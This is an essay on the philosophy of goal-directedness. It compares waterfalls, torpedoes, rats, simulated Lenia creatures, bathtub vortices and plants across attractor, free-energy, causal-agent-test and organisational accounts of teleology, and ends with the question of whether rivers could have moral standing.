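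The analogy is weaker for the fall itself, because nothing in the air brings a displaced drop back as the funnel's sides would. The water in the earlier example took 3.2 seconds to fall 50 metres. If a gust gives a drop a sideways speed of one metre per second after the first second, the drop lands about 2.2 metres to the side. Water sent down the cliff in a narrow pipe would arrive more reliably, but like the ball in the tube, it would have less claim to a goal. The river leading to the fall therefore fits the field view best.

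Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, argues against the general assumption that rocks and water have no goals. He would presumably be less troubled by the reviewer's waterfall counterexample than Kodaj is.

The reviewer's remark that the pool does not direct the water still identifies a difference from the torpedo. The sound that guides the torpedo comes from the ship, so the sound field moves when the ship turns. The pool contributes almost nothing to the gravity that guides the water. Hawthorne and Nolan's rock is closer to the torpedo in this respect than the waterfall is, because the Earth's pull points towards the Earth's centre. But it would be too strict to require that a goal produce its own field. A driverless car's goal can be an address even though the signals that guide the car come from satellites.

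*Field goals*, a conference abstract, suggests testing whether a field exists by imagining it gone and asking whether anything else could account for the behaviour. This test gives the same result for the torpedo and the water, since the torpedo could not find a silent ship and the water would not fall without gravity. The abstract also says that fields guide, mechanisms respond to guidance, and non-teleological objects do neither. The torpedo responds using microphones and a rudder, while the ball in the funnel has only its mass. If having mass is enough to count as responding to gravity, every stone on a slope responds to a field. If not, it is hard to see why the ball should have a goal.

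### Measuring how goal-directed something is

Both views are easier to accept if having a goal is a matter of degree. Tugby is inclined to count a system as goal-directed even if it is only slightly plastic and persistent. He notes that Braithwaite also required little of a goal-directed system, and suspects that Rosenblueth and Wiener would have agreed, because in 1950 they gave a magnetic compass as an example of one. McShea and Babcock likewise use field theory to argue against sharp divisions between systems with goals and systems without them.

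Tugby cites a 2020 paper by Lee and McShea, *Operationalizing goal directedness*, among the works that develop the idea that plasticity and persistence come in degrees. To operationalise a concept is to tie it to something one can observe and measure. Ernest Nagel had already suggested in 1961 that a system is more strongly organised towards a goal if it can compensate for a wider range of changes. It is surprisingly difficult to turn Nagel's criterion into a number that gives sensible results.

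One could, for example, measure plasticity by the greatest distance from which a thing reaches its goal, in multiples of its own length. This lets us compare a bacterium with a torpedo. The table uses invented but reasonable figures.

| Thing and end | Length of the thing | Greatest distance | Distance in own lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium reaching food | 0.002 mm | 1 mm | 500 |
| Torpedo reaching a ship | 6 m | 2 km | 333 |
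| Ball reaching the bottom of a funnel | 1 cm | 20 cm | 20 |
| Raindrop reaching the pool below a waterfall | 2 mm | 20 km | 10,000,000 |

The first three are in about the order one would expect, but the raindrop scores 20,000 times higher than the bacterium. Measuring the proportion of successful starting points instead has a different fault, because the result depends on how large an area the tester chooses. If the torpedo can detect the ship by sound from up to two kilometres away and the tests cover a circle four kilometres in radius, it succeeds from only a quarter of the area, while the ball succeeds from everywhere in its funnel.

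Persistence looks more promising. The torpedo can recover from kelp, a current and a change in the ship's course, whereas water recovers from boulders but does not follow a pool that someone has moved. But if a hundred sizes of boulder counted as a hundred different disturbances, the water would recover from most of them. Someone has to decide which disturbances differ enough to count separately, and how much weight to give each.

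Babcock and McShea distinguish three kinds of freedom, each of which comes in degrees. Lateral freedom comes from bumps. Field-overlap freedom comes from a second field, as when wind blows a beach ball upstream. Autonomous freedom comes from fields inside the thing. They remark that a ball in a funnel has more lateral freedom than a prisoner chained to a wall but almost no autonomous freedom, while the prisoner can think about whatever he likes. So someone who says that a waterfall is less goal-directed than a rat has to say which kind of freedom the waterfall has less of.

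### When nearly everything has a goal

Nagel worried that "goal-directed" would distinguish nothing if it applied to nearly every process. Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree answers part of this worry, because a concept that applies to everything can still distinguish things by amount. Everything has a temperature, for example, but differences in temperature explain why one pan of water boils and another does not. Nagel can hardly object to degrees as such, since he used them himself and suggested that there may be no clear cut-off.

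The comparison with temperature also implies that the amounts on a scale of goal-directedness would have to explain something. Field theory does identify a real similarity between the torpedo, the migrating cell and the ball, since each is inside something larger that brings it back. This explains why they recover from small disturbances, and it implies that they would stop recovering if the field disappeared. But a greater amount of the same thing does not explain the rat's detour around a closed door. The smell of the food gets weaker as the rat walks away, so it cannot be guiding the rat at that moment.

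Babcock and McShea can explain this only by autonomous freedom. In what he says is speculation, McShea suggests that a want is itself a kind of field, a large process in the brain that directs smaller ones. Someone who wants to post a letter may stop to pick up a newspaper, answer the phone and drive around a closed road, and still get to the post office because the want persists. If he is right, the rat differs from the water because it has internal fields that can direct it against external ones. Nagel was trying to preserve much the same distinction between animals and pendulums.

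The defence that goal-directedness comes in degrees therefore works best when the degrees are of autonomy. A waterfall is highly plastic, so a scale of plasticity cannot show that it is only slightly goal-directed. A scale of autonomy can, though not all lifeless things score zero on it. Babcock and McShea think a hurricane probably has a little autonomy, because the warm air flowing through it builds an eye wall, which in turn shapes the whole storm.

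## A simulated creature: goals as attractors, and formal tests

A scale of autonomy requires separating what a thing contributes to its behaviour from what its surroundings contribute. Some researchers look for goals in the equations that describe how a system changes. Others change the consequences of the system's actions and check whether its behaviour changes too.

### Attractors far from equilibrium

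Heylighen (2022) proposes in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* that a goal is an attractor far from equilibrium. A system is far from equilibrium if it needs a continual flow of energy or matter through it to stay as it is. For example, a body in a cool room needs food to stay at 37 degrees. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is at equilibrium, so it stays there without any such flow.

Heylighen argues that treating goals as attractors explains plasticity, persistence and negative feedback without backward causation or conscious intention. A system returns to its course after a push because it is still in the same basin of attraction. A push that took it out of the basin would end its pursuit of that goal.

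The restriction excludes the marble and the hanging pendulum but not the pendulum of a spring-driven clock, although regular swinging does not seem to be its goal.

Whether the restriction excludes a waterfall depends on what counts as the system. A single kilogram of water loses its energy in the fall and comes to rest in the pool, so like the marble it ends at equilibrium. The standing curve of water between the lip and the pool never comes to rest. If five cubic metres of water a second fall 50 metres, they release about 2.5 megawatts. A board held briefly across the stream breaks the curve, but the curve regains its shape a few seconds after the board is removed. The waterfall is therefore an attractor far from equilibrium, and under Heylighen's definition its goal is to keep its shape. That goal is almost as odd as reaching the pool, which is the goal Kodaj's reviewer had in mind.

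Heylighen might say that a steady flow isn't enough, and that a goal-directed system must also maintain itself. He argues that resilient attractors tend to form in self-maintaining networks of chemical reactions, and he treats these networks as a model of the first goal-directed systems. A waterfall does nothing to keep its river flowing, so this requirement would exclude it. But the requirement would also exclude thermostats, which *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, CLEA's description of a research project led by Heylighen, lists among the systems with goals.

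Deacon and García-Valdecasas, in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, also look for something more than a flow. They start from the tendency of self-organising processes to undermine themselves, much as a waterfall wears away its own cliff. They describe how such processes could be linked so that each provides the conditions that keep the other going within limits.

### Creatures in Lenia

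Heylighen's restriction may also exclude too much. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, make this objection using a computer simulation called Lenia. It is a continuous cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow one rule. Each cell holds a number between 0 and 1, which changes at every step:

new value = old value + Δt × G(U)

Here U is a weighted average of the values of the cells around a given cell, G is a fixed function that turns this average into growth or decay, and Δt is the step size. The program sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. With a suitable rule and starting pattern, a blob forms that glides across the grid and keeps its shape, although nothing in the rule describes a blob. Researchers call these blobs creatures.

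The obstacles were hidden regions rather than walls, and their cells contribute nothing to their neighbours' averages. The program adds up the weighted contributions of the visible cells and divides by their share of the total weight. For example, if a hidden region covers a quarter of a cell's surroundings by weight and the visible cells contribute 0.12, the average is 0.12 ÷ 0.75, or 0.16. This disturbs the creature because the visible cells are seldom representative of the whole.

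Cool and colleagues started each of four creatures in the middle of ten environments, facing each of 360 directions, and followed the resulting 14,400 runs for 2,000 steps. Three of the creatures tended to turn away from hidden regions, which they call agnosiophobia, or fear of the unknown.

The Orbium, which survived longest on average, went straight until a hidden region came within range of the cells on one flank. It then turned away, more sharply the closer it got, but it did this less well when it met a region head-on. Another creature often slid along the edge of a region, then shot off in a new direction. Sometimes it collapsed into a pulsating shape and re-formed travelling the opposite way. The third mostly skirted the edges, and the fourth died, its pattern fading away, when it met a hidden region.

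To find out why, Cool and colleagues put a permanent, hidden three-by-three-cell patch at each point of each creature's body in turn. They counted a creature as recovered once its mix of cell values returned to the range recorded in undisturbed creatures. Large turns followed only long recoveries in which the creature's shape became badly distorted. The spots where a patch produced large turns lay next to spots where a patch was fatal. In the Orbium, the turning spots shield the fatal core, so the creature usually turns before an obstacle can kill it. The creature that always died has its fatal zone along its front edge.

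Cool and colleagues explain this by the form of the attractor, which is a family of states with the same shape at every position and heading. After a disturbance within the basin of attraction, the creature regains its shape, but nothing restores its old heading. They tentatively suggest that its goal is to persist as a recognisable pattern.

Lenia has no obvious variable for energy, so Heylighen's restriction excludes its creatures. Cool and colleagues object that these creatures meet many of the classic criteria for having goals. They add that the restriction could exclude any system whose use of energy is unusual or hard to identify, however rich its behaviour. They report that Heylighen made the restriction because a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl does not show "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness". They would prefer a single scale for balls, Lenia creatures and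 organisms, based on how complex their attractors are.

The computer running Lenia would consume electricity even if the grid were blank, so its need for power is not evidence about the creatures.

A better reply is that the evidence for goals in Lenia is modest. Cool and colleagues picked stable patterns from a catalogue, so we should expect most of them to recover their shape. The turning is more surprising, because nobody designed or selected for it. But a drop of water sliding across a very hot pan also regains its shape and changes direction after hitting the rim. The Orbium turns before its body reaches the hidden region, but only because its cells' averages include cells beyond its body, much as two magnets repel each other before they touch. Cool and colleagues also acknowledge that these particular creatures happen to turn away from the danger and could have turned towards it instead.

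The Orbium does not resume its old heading after passing an obstacle, whereas a rat that has gone around a closed door heads for the food again. If the Orbium has a goal, it is to keep its shape rather than to reach a particular place.

### Free energy measured in bits

The free-energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, uses a statistical quantity instead of a physical energy. It describes a self-organising system as if the system had a model of its surroundings and acted to keep what it senses close to what the model predicts. The quantity that falls is variational free energy:

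F = −log P(o | m) + D[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o, m)]

The first term is the surprisal of an observation *o*, which is large if the model *m* makes *o* improbable. In the second term, *s* stands for the hidden causes of *o*, and Q is the system's current estimate of them. D measures how far this estimate is from the best one that the model and the observation allow. Since D is never negative, F is never less than the surprisal.

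Suppose that in someone's model it rains on 30 per cent of nights, and the pavement is wet in the morning 90 per cent of the time after rain and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. The pavement is therefore wet on 34 per cent of mornings, and seeing it wet has a surprisal of 1.56 bits. If the person sees the wet pavement but still puts the chance of rain last night at 30 per cent, F is 2.37 bits. Raising that estimate to 79 per cent, the best estimate given the wet pavement, lowers F to 1.56 bits.

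Variational free energy is measured in bits and depends on a model, so nothing in this calculation is an energy in the way that the physical free energy perfume loses as it spreads, measured in joules, is one. People also call a Lyapunov function an "energy" when it isn't one.

A system can also reduce its free energy by acting. *Carving teleology at its joints* (Beni and Friston, 2024) gives the example of an overheated organism, which can either revise its estimate of how hot it is or move into the shade.

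Beni and Friston apply the principle even to a cup of tea cooling in a cold room, so it does not by itself distinguish rats from waterfalls. They therefore grade goal-directedness by how far into the past or future a system's model reaches. The tea ranks lowest because how fast it cools depends only on how much warmer than the room it is now, though it has a goal in the basic sense that it keeps approaching room temperature. They also rank evolution low, since natural selection does not model its future consequences.

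Someone who adds cold milk to her tea ranks much higher. She expects the tea to scald her otherwise, so her model covers the outcomes of actions she may never take. Beni and Friston describe such a person as minimising *expected* free energy, which is roughly how undesirable she expects an action's outcome to be, minus the information she expects to gain from the action. A cautious sip might scald her slightly, but she would learn how hot the tea is.

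Falling water is in the same category as the tea. Its position and velocity at the lip are enough to predict the next three seconds, and its fall can be described without reference to any expectations about the pool. Beni and Friston could therefore say that the waterfall has a goal in the basic sense but not the kind of goal a rat has. A rat that takes the long way round a closed door because it expects food at the end would rank much higher than the water.

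This seems right about rats and water, but it depends on what counts as having a model. Beni and Friston contrast the tea, whose future depends only on its present state, with planners, whose behaviour takes possible futures into account. But a rat's expectations are in its brain, so they are part of its present state too. The difference must be that some part of the rat represents outcomes that have not happened. Beni and Friston warn against taking the features of such models literally, and if the model exists only in a scientist's description, the model's depth is not yet a property of the rat.

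Grading by foresight would also rank a foetus closer to the tea than to the tea drinker, since a foetus presumably has no expectations about being born. This is awkward because a foetus's growth is a standard example of a process with a goal.

### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test to identify the agents in AI systems without having to find a model inside them. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

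The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. A mouse that tries to go right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. The table adds three changes an experimenter could make.

| Situation | Chance of cheese if the mouse tries to go left | Chance if it tries to go right | Better choice |
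|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 30% | 70% | Right |
| The cheese is on the left nine times out of ten | 70% | 30% | Left |
| The mouse slips three-quarters of the time | 70% | 30% | Left |
| A strong draught always blows the mouse to the left | 10% | 10% | Neither |

The experimenter first moves the cheese or changes the ice, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. If the mouse changes its choice, it may be choosing for the sake of the consequences. To check, the experimenter turns on the draught, so that the choice has no effect, and moves the cheese again. A mouse that was choosing for the sake of the cheese now has no reason to respond to the move. If its choice still follows the cheese, something else must connect them, such as a reflex that turns its head towards the smell.

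To find out which consequence the mouse is after, the experimenter also makes the supply of cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then ignores changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. In this example, cheese has no further effects that could explain why it matters to the mouse, so the test identifies cheese as the goal.

A rat that knows its maze passes the test. If someone closes the short corridor to the food, the rat learns to take the long one, and it goes back to the short one when the door reopens. If someone brought the food to wherever the rat went, the doors would no longer matter.

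We can apply the test to the river when it is dammed and its valley has two gaps, one 8 metres above the lip and the other at 8.2 metres. The river's "action" is to spill through the lower gap, and it fails the test because it would spill there whether the gap led to the sea or to a desert. Raising the lower gap by half a metre would send the water through the other one, but that changes a cause of the spill rather than a consequence.

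The test seems to give the wrong result for a slightly different valley. Suppose the lower gap leads to a small hollow with no other way out. The hollow fills, the water backs up, and the lake rises another 20 centimetres until it spills through the higher gap. If the lower gap led to an open valley instead, the river would keep using it. So the river behaves differently when its action has a different consequence. Cutting off the effect of its action also removes the difference, since a pump that kept the hollow empty would let the river use the lower gap forever. But the river still doesn't seem to have a goal.

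Kenton and colleagues could answer that the mouse learns a new rule, while the river always follows the same one. Water leaves by the lowest available way out, and a full hollow is no longer a way out. This is a good answer if there is a principled distinction between a system's rule and the circumstances in which it follows the rule. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises Kenton and colleagues for leaving this distinction undefined. The same causal model can be written with or without separate variables for the rules, and their procedure finds an agent in one version but not the other.

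The result also depends on how much of a thing's history one includes. A thermostat would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, so by itself it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as one. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight into where simple agents get their goals. A natural waterfall fails the test even with its history included, because nobody chose the river's course with the pool in mind, but an ornamental cascade considered together with its gardener would pass.

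### Is there a fact to measure?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also proposes a numerical measure. A thing is directed at a goal to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal as well as possible. A mouse that wanders at random scores lowest, and one that always takes the single best step towards the cheese scores highest.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such number is objective. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so random movement works as well as any plan. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* includes a result that nothing can be directed at an outcome it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this result may rule out saying that a stone craves cheese. They think the black hole case is less clear, because one can model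 the mouse's choices as leading to different states that are equally good. Water above a waterfall is much like this mouse, since every route down the valley leads to the pool.

Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally that goals have no definite level of detail. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and it may want it now or be willing to wait. One can always add another condition to the description of the goal, and they see no general way to tell which description is right. The same problem arises in the dispute over whether water's goal is this pool or any lower place. Mice that watch each other raise a further problem, because each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too long to carry out.

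They argue that looking inside the system does not help either. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained a second program to identify which task each network had learned from the numbers inside it. The second program did no better than guessing. They infer that a goal leaves no distinctive mark inside a system, because very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a model fits a system.

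The experiment is weak evidence for this conclusion. Anyone could probably find out what a network had learned by giving it examples of both tasks and seeing which ones it sorted correctly. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the second program may have been the wrong kind to detect the difference. The need for long calculations does not show that there is no fact to find, since weather forecasting needs them too and there is still a fact about what the weather will be.

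The objection about detail is stronger, but experiments can settle many of the questions it raises. An experimenter can swap the cheese for another piece, replace it with bread, or delay the meal by an hour. Some descriptions will remain undecided, just as no exact height separates hills from mountains, even though Everest is objectively higher than a molehill.

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, gives a different argument that goal-directedness depends on an observer. She equates pursuing a goal with a fall in entropy, which happens when many possible starting states lead to a few final ones. Rain meets this condition when it lands anywhere in a drainage basin 20 kilometres across and then passes through a pool 20 metres across. The area in which the water might be shrinks a millionfold, which removes about 20 bits of uncertainty about its position.

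The laws of physics preserve this information, so it must go elsewhere, for example into the motion of molecules in the ground. Samengo concludes that a goal appears only when an observer draws the system's boundary to exclude those molecules. On her view, observers usually ascribe purposes only when the source of the order is hidden or too hard to represent. This would explain why nobody ascribes a purpose to the rain, since anyone can see the slope it runs down.

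But observers do not decide what happens inside a boundary once they have drawn it. Rajcic and Søgaard say that a measure shows only the fit between a model and a system, but the person who chose the model does not decide whether it fits. If we suppose that water seeks lower ground, we can predict much of what a river does. If we suppose only that it runs downhill, we can predict all of that, and also that it will get stuck in hollows. If we suppose only that the rat follows the strongest smell, we would predict that it stays at the closed door, but the rat leaves.

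Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state the assumptions behind them. This is good advice, but there may still be a fact about whether the rat seeks food.

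## A bathtub vortex and a plant: self-maintenance, benefit and moral status

When someone pulls the plug from a bath, a whirlpool often forms over the drain. The water speeds up as it gets closer to the hole. If friction takes away little of its rotation, water that circles at one centimetre per second 20 centimetres from the hole will circle at ten centimetres per second two centimetres from it. The vortex keeps its shape even though the water in it changes every few seconds, and it soon forms again after someone passes a hand through it.

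A sunflower in a pot also depends on a flow. On a warm day its roots may take up a litre of water, nearly all of which evaporates from its leaves, and the plant dies if the supply stops for long. Most people would say the water is good for the sunflower, but hardly anyone would say a running tap is good for the vortex. Bedau thinks this difference explains why some systems that return to a steady state have goals and others do not.

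### What the marble lacks

Bedau rejects attempts to exclude marbles and pendulums because they lack complexity, and proposes instead that they have no goals because their return to equilibrium is of no value to anything. A woodpecker benefits from its search for grubs, and the owners of a steam engine benefit from its governor, but a marble can roll back to the bottom of a bowl without benefiting anything.

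His diagnosis also explains why diseased kidneys that hold an animal's blood at 93 per cent water are failing to reach 90 per cent rather than succeeding at reaching 93. The goal is 90 per cent because that is the level that benefits the animal.

To test the diagnosis, Bedau imagines two cases in which the marble does provide a benefit. In one, an animal has an organ like a marble in a bowl, and keeps its balance by keeping the marble at the bottom. (Crayfish have something similar, a sac in which grains press on sensitive hairs.) In the other, people test how stable a surface is by setting a bowl with a marble in it on top. In both, the marble obeys the same laws of motion as before, but it now has a function and belongs to a system with a goal. Bedau concludes that how a system moves does not determine whether it has a goal.

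Someone might reply that what matters is the larger system around the marble, which is much more complex than a bowl. Bedau answers that a solar system with many planets, moons and comets could also contain a simple equilibrium system without either system having a goal. So complex surroundings alone are not enough for a goal. But a solar system is not organised like an animal, so the example doesn't show that the benefit matters and the animal's organisation does not.

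The examples are also better evidence about functions than about goals. Bedau says only that the marble becomes part of a goal-directed system, and a coat peg can be part of such a system without having a goal itself.

Bedau proposes that benefit is necessary but not sufficient for having a goal. A waterfall that stirs oxygen into a pool benefits the fish there, but it does not fall in order to help them. He adds in a note that actual benefit is not quite necessary either, since it can be enough that a suitable person believed or intended that there would be a benefit. For example, a headache pill that doesn't work is still for curing headaches.

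### Why water is good for a plant

According to Bedau, saying that X is good for Y amounts roughly to three claims:

1. Y is the kind of thing that has interests of its own.
2. Y's good does not depend on the value that anyone else places on Y.
3. X promotes Y's interests or is part of them.

Water is good for a sunflower because the sunflower has interests, such as surviving and flourishing, and water promotes them. This would be true even if nobody liked sunflowers. Water is in the plant's interests even though the plant presumably has no attitudes and so cannot take an interest in water.

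The vortex needs water too, but Bedau denies that it has any interests for the water to promote. A running tap makes it last longer without making it better off. If lasting longer were automatically an interest, the vortex would meet the third condition as easily as the plant does, so the first condition has to exclude it. Bedau admits that he would need a theory of value to explain why plants have interests while stones and solar systems do not. He relies instead on the view being widely shared. So his diagnosis replaces the question of why a plant has a goal with the question of why it has a good of its own.

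Another objection is that nature contains no value for goals to depend on. Bedau quotes the philosopher J. Baird Callicott, who wrote that there would be no good or evil if all consciousness disappeared. Bedau replies that he needs only the kind of goodness involved in health, not justice or moral rightness, and that botanists can observe whether a plant is healthy. His theory would still hold if Callicott were right, because goals would then depend on observers just as values do.

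### Bad ends and pointless ones

Kodaj discusses a formula that Bedau proposed in 1992 for parts of organisms. In its generalised form, *x* does F in order to achieve G if and only if *x* does F *because* doing F contributes to G and G is good. For example, the heart beats in order to circulate blood because its beating contributes to circulation and circulation is good for the animal. The formula improves on merely requiring a benefit because it excludes the waterfall, which supplies oxygen to the fish but does not fall because they need it.

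Kodaj objects that ends can be bad. The idea that human history has destruction as its goal may be false, but it does not seem contradictory. Ends can also be pointless. A man who sets out, for no particular reason, to count the blades of grass in his garden clearly has a goal, although reaching it would be neither good nor bad.

Some bad ends are less of a problem for Bedau's account because it treats goodness as relative to a beneficiary. The lancet fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass and clamp its jaws on it, where a sheep is likely to eat both ant and fluke. This is bad for the ant but good for the fluke, which breeds in sheep. A catastrophe that benefited nobody would be a harder case, unless somebody had mistakenly expected it to do good.

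The grass-counting case seems the stronger objection. Kodaj reports the suggestion that the man must either need the number for something or have a compulsion, and replies that neither need be true. The exception for believed benefits does not help, since the man need not think that counting will benefit him. Nor does it help to say that getting what one wants is always good for one, however trivial it is. Finishing the count would then be good for the man only because it is his goal, so its goodness could not explain why he has the goal. Kodaj accepts that the formula may be entirely adequate for biological functions, and it does seem to work much better for the function of a heart than for a hobby.

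He also asks what "because" means in the formula. If it means causation, it is hard to see how circulation's being *good* could make a heart beat. Circulation itself helps by bringing oxygen to the heart muscle, but it would do so whether or not we called it good. If "because" refers to what a fact consists in, as when a statue exists because its clay has a certain shape, the formula is wrong about hearts, since a heart's beating does not consist in the benefits of circulation.

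Bedau raises the worry that his account is circular. He explains a thing's goal by its good, while a tradition going back to Aristotle explains a thing's good by its natural end. On that view, rain is good for an acorn because it helps the acorn become an oak. Bedau gives three replies. One can combine his account with a different theory of value. Even combined with the Aristotelian theory, it might not be circular, depending on the details. And if it were, the two theories could still be informative, because it is not obvious that goals involve goodness or that goodness involves goals.

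The last reply is fair, but it does not help with disputed cases. Buying and selling also explain each other, but knowing only that every purchase is a sale does not tell us whether a particular handover was either. Similarly, if we know only that anything with goals has a good of its own, and vice versa, we can consistently say that the vortex has both or neither. To decide, we need a way to find out whether something has a good of its own without first asking about its goals.

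### Parts that keep each other going

In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) defend an organisational account, arguing that an organism has a goal because what it does helps to keep it in existence. A sunflower's roots take up water, its leaves use some of it to make sugar, and its stem carries both. Roots, leaves and stem all wear out, and the plant can repair each only because the others are working.

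Mossio and Bich call such parts constraints, because the parts channel a flow of matter and energy, and call their mutual dependence closure. The plant's goal is the set of conditions on which its existence depends. A knife's purpose, by contrast, is to cut, not to keep itself in existence.

A circle of causes is not enough for Mossio and Bich, who exclude circles in which one thing merely turns into another while outside conditions determine what happens. The water cycle seems to be one of these, because the Sun and the shape of the land determine how the water circulates.

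Many biologists would explain a plant's goals by natural selection instead. Leaves are for making sugar because sugar-making leaves helped earlier plants reproduce. Mossio and Bich object that selection can act only on organisms that already manage to stay alive, so the goals involved in staying alive must come from somewhere else.

In *A Functional Naturalism*, Nguyen supports this with a case that he expects to become real, in which biologists build a living cell from lifeless molecules. The cell has no ancestors, so natural selection has not shaped it, yet the part that takes in energy has the function of keeping the cell alive. To argue that this function does not come from the builder's intentions, Nguyen imagines a builder who, after a blow to the head, confuses that part with the part that stores information, but puts every molecule in the right place. The part's function is still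 to take in energy, although the builder meant it to do something else.

If the parts of an organism depend on each other, a part can work badly by the standard of what the others need. Barandiaran and Rama give the example of a heart, whose function is to pump blood at the rate the rest of the body needs. Failure then matters to the body and not only to an observer. They argue that this account allows for error, whereas defining goals simply as attractors does not. Death is an attractor for every animal, so if every attractor were a goal, death would be every animal's ultimate goal.

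It is less clear that the account excludes the vortex. The core of a bathtub vortex is a column of air that takes up part of the drain hole, so the bath empties more slowly. Suppose 150 litres would drain at 0.5 litres a second without a vortex and 0.4 with one. The bath then takes 375 seconds to empty instead of 300, so the vortex has helped to prolong its own existence by 75 seconds.

Scientists call vortices and flames dissipative structures, because they last only while they use up a supply of energy. Mossio and Bich think it very unlikely that anything outside biology has closure, but they leave open whether dissipative structures constrain themselves in some simpler way. If these structures do, Mossio and Bich accept that goals exist outside biology.

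A river raises the same question, because it cuts its bed and the deeper bed keeps the water in the same course, which deepens the bed further. Barandiaran and Rama compare a single habit to this process, since a habit gets stronger each time someone acts on it. But they think a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, and that a proper standard for behaviour requires a web of habits that depend on each other. By this test, one loop between water and riverbed is not enough to set such a standard.

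Bich (2024) has since revised the account himself. *Organisational teleology 2.0* argues that accounts based on closure focus too narrowly on how organisms produce and replace their parts, and that biological goals depend on how organisms *control* their internal processes to maintain themselves.

This distinguishes the plant from the vortex much more clearly. When the soil dries out, a hormone makes the pores in the sunflower's leaves close, so the plant loses less water. The pores do for the plant roughly what a governor does for an engine, but the plant grew them itself and might die without them. If someone turns down the tap feeding the vortex, it shrinks, and no part of it responds by saving water.

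López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, also look at where a system's standards come from. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all return to a characteristic state, but a thermostat's user chooses its temperature, whereas a cell's standards come from the processes that keep rebuilding it. They define goal-directedness as maintenance biased towards viability, roughly a tendency to preserve the organisation a system needs to keep existing.

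They distinguish this from agency, which also requires the system to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. A plant that closes its pores in dry soil could therefore have a goal without being an agent. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because many plants begin to open their pores before dawn, apparently in anticipation of light.

### Who benefits?

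In *On the naturalisation of teleology*, García-Valdecasas (2021) argues that theories of this kind explain how a system produces itself without showing that anything benefits. He starts with an older theory, autopoiesis, which Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the early 1970s. They described a living thing as a network of processes that continually produces its own components. García-Valdecasas objects that some lifeless chemistry fits this description. Suppose molecule A speeds up the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A. The set produces more of itself, but no molecule benefits, because each new A is a different molecule from the old one. The *kind* of molecule doesn't benefit either, because a kind is only an abstraction.

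Maturana and Varela excluded such reactions because they do not make their own boundary. A test tube, for example, holds the molecules together, and without it they would drift apart and the reaction would stop. A cell, by contrast, makes the membrane that holds it together. García-Valdecasas thinks the exclusion is somewhat arbitrary in a theory that defines life by its organisation, not its materials. But a boundary that a system makes for itself is plausibly part of its organisation.

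García-Valdecasas thinks that the organisational account does better than autopoiesis but still fails to identify a beneficiary, because parts that support each other may not form an individual for whose sake they work. He also warns that something can be necessary for an effect without existing for the sake of it, as hearts are necessary for heart attacks. Mossio and Bich have a good answer to this second objection, since heart attacks do not help to maintain the heart, but it is harder for them to identify a beneficiary.

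His own solution is teleodynamics, Terrence Deacon's theory of linked self-organising processes. He denies that whirlpools and candle flames have goals, because he thinks a self-organising process by itself uses up whatever drives it as fast as possible. This seems doubtful as a general rule. A vortex makes an upturned bottle empty faster, because air can get in through the middle, but it makes an open bath drain more slowly.

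The autogen, a hypothetical particle rather like a virus, is Deacon's model of two processes that keep each other from running down. It contains molecules that speed up each other's production, as A, B and C do, and produce pieces of a shell as a by-product. The pieces assemble around the molecules and stop the reaction before it uses up all the raw materials nearby. If something breaks the shell, the reaction starts again and produces a new one. According to García-Valdecasas, the beneficiary is the whole that the two processes preserve.

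The autogen maintains itself better than a vortex does, but it is not obvious that it benefits. On Bedau's view, helping something persist is not enough to be good for it. Anyone who denies that the tap benefits the vortex can ask why a new shell benefits the autogen. García-Valdecasas anticipates the objection that his theory presupposes benefit, but he does not think a theory has to leave benefit out to explain it.

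The most promising answer may be that a thing has a good of its own if it can be in a state that fails to meet the needs of its own parts. A wilted sunflower still exists, but its leaves lack the water they need to make the sugar its roots depend on. A weak vortex is only smaller than a strong one, and no part of it needs it to be larger. This answer does not cover the man counting grass, whose body works equally well whether or not he finishes. It may explain why an organism has interests, but it does not explain everything a person can aim at.

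### The moral standing of rivers

Bedau says that the philosopher Paul Taylor (not the Taylor who wrote about feedback in 1950) influenced his view of what it is for something to be good for a thing. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), Paul Taylor defended biocentrism, the view that every living thing has moral standing. If a tree has moral standing, we should take its good into account for its own sake, not just because somebody owns it or enjoys its shade. Taylor described each organism as a teleological centre of life, because its growth and activity tend to preserve it and realise its own good, whether or not it is conscious. He did not think that having a good of its own proves that a thing deserves respect, so he argued separately that living things do.

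If moral standing depends on having goals, an overbroad definition of goals could give rivers moral standing. Damming a river would then wrong the river itself, even if no person, fish or plant was worse off. A biocentrist could accept this, but it would greatly change a view that is supposed to be about living things.

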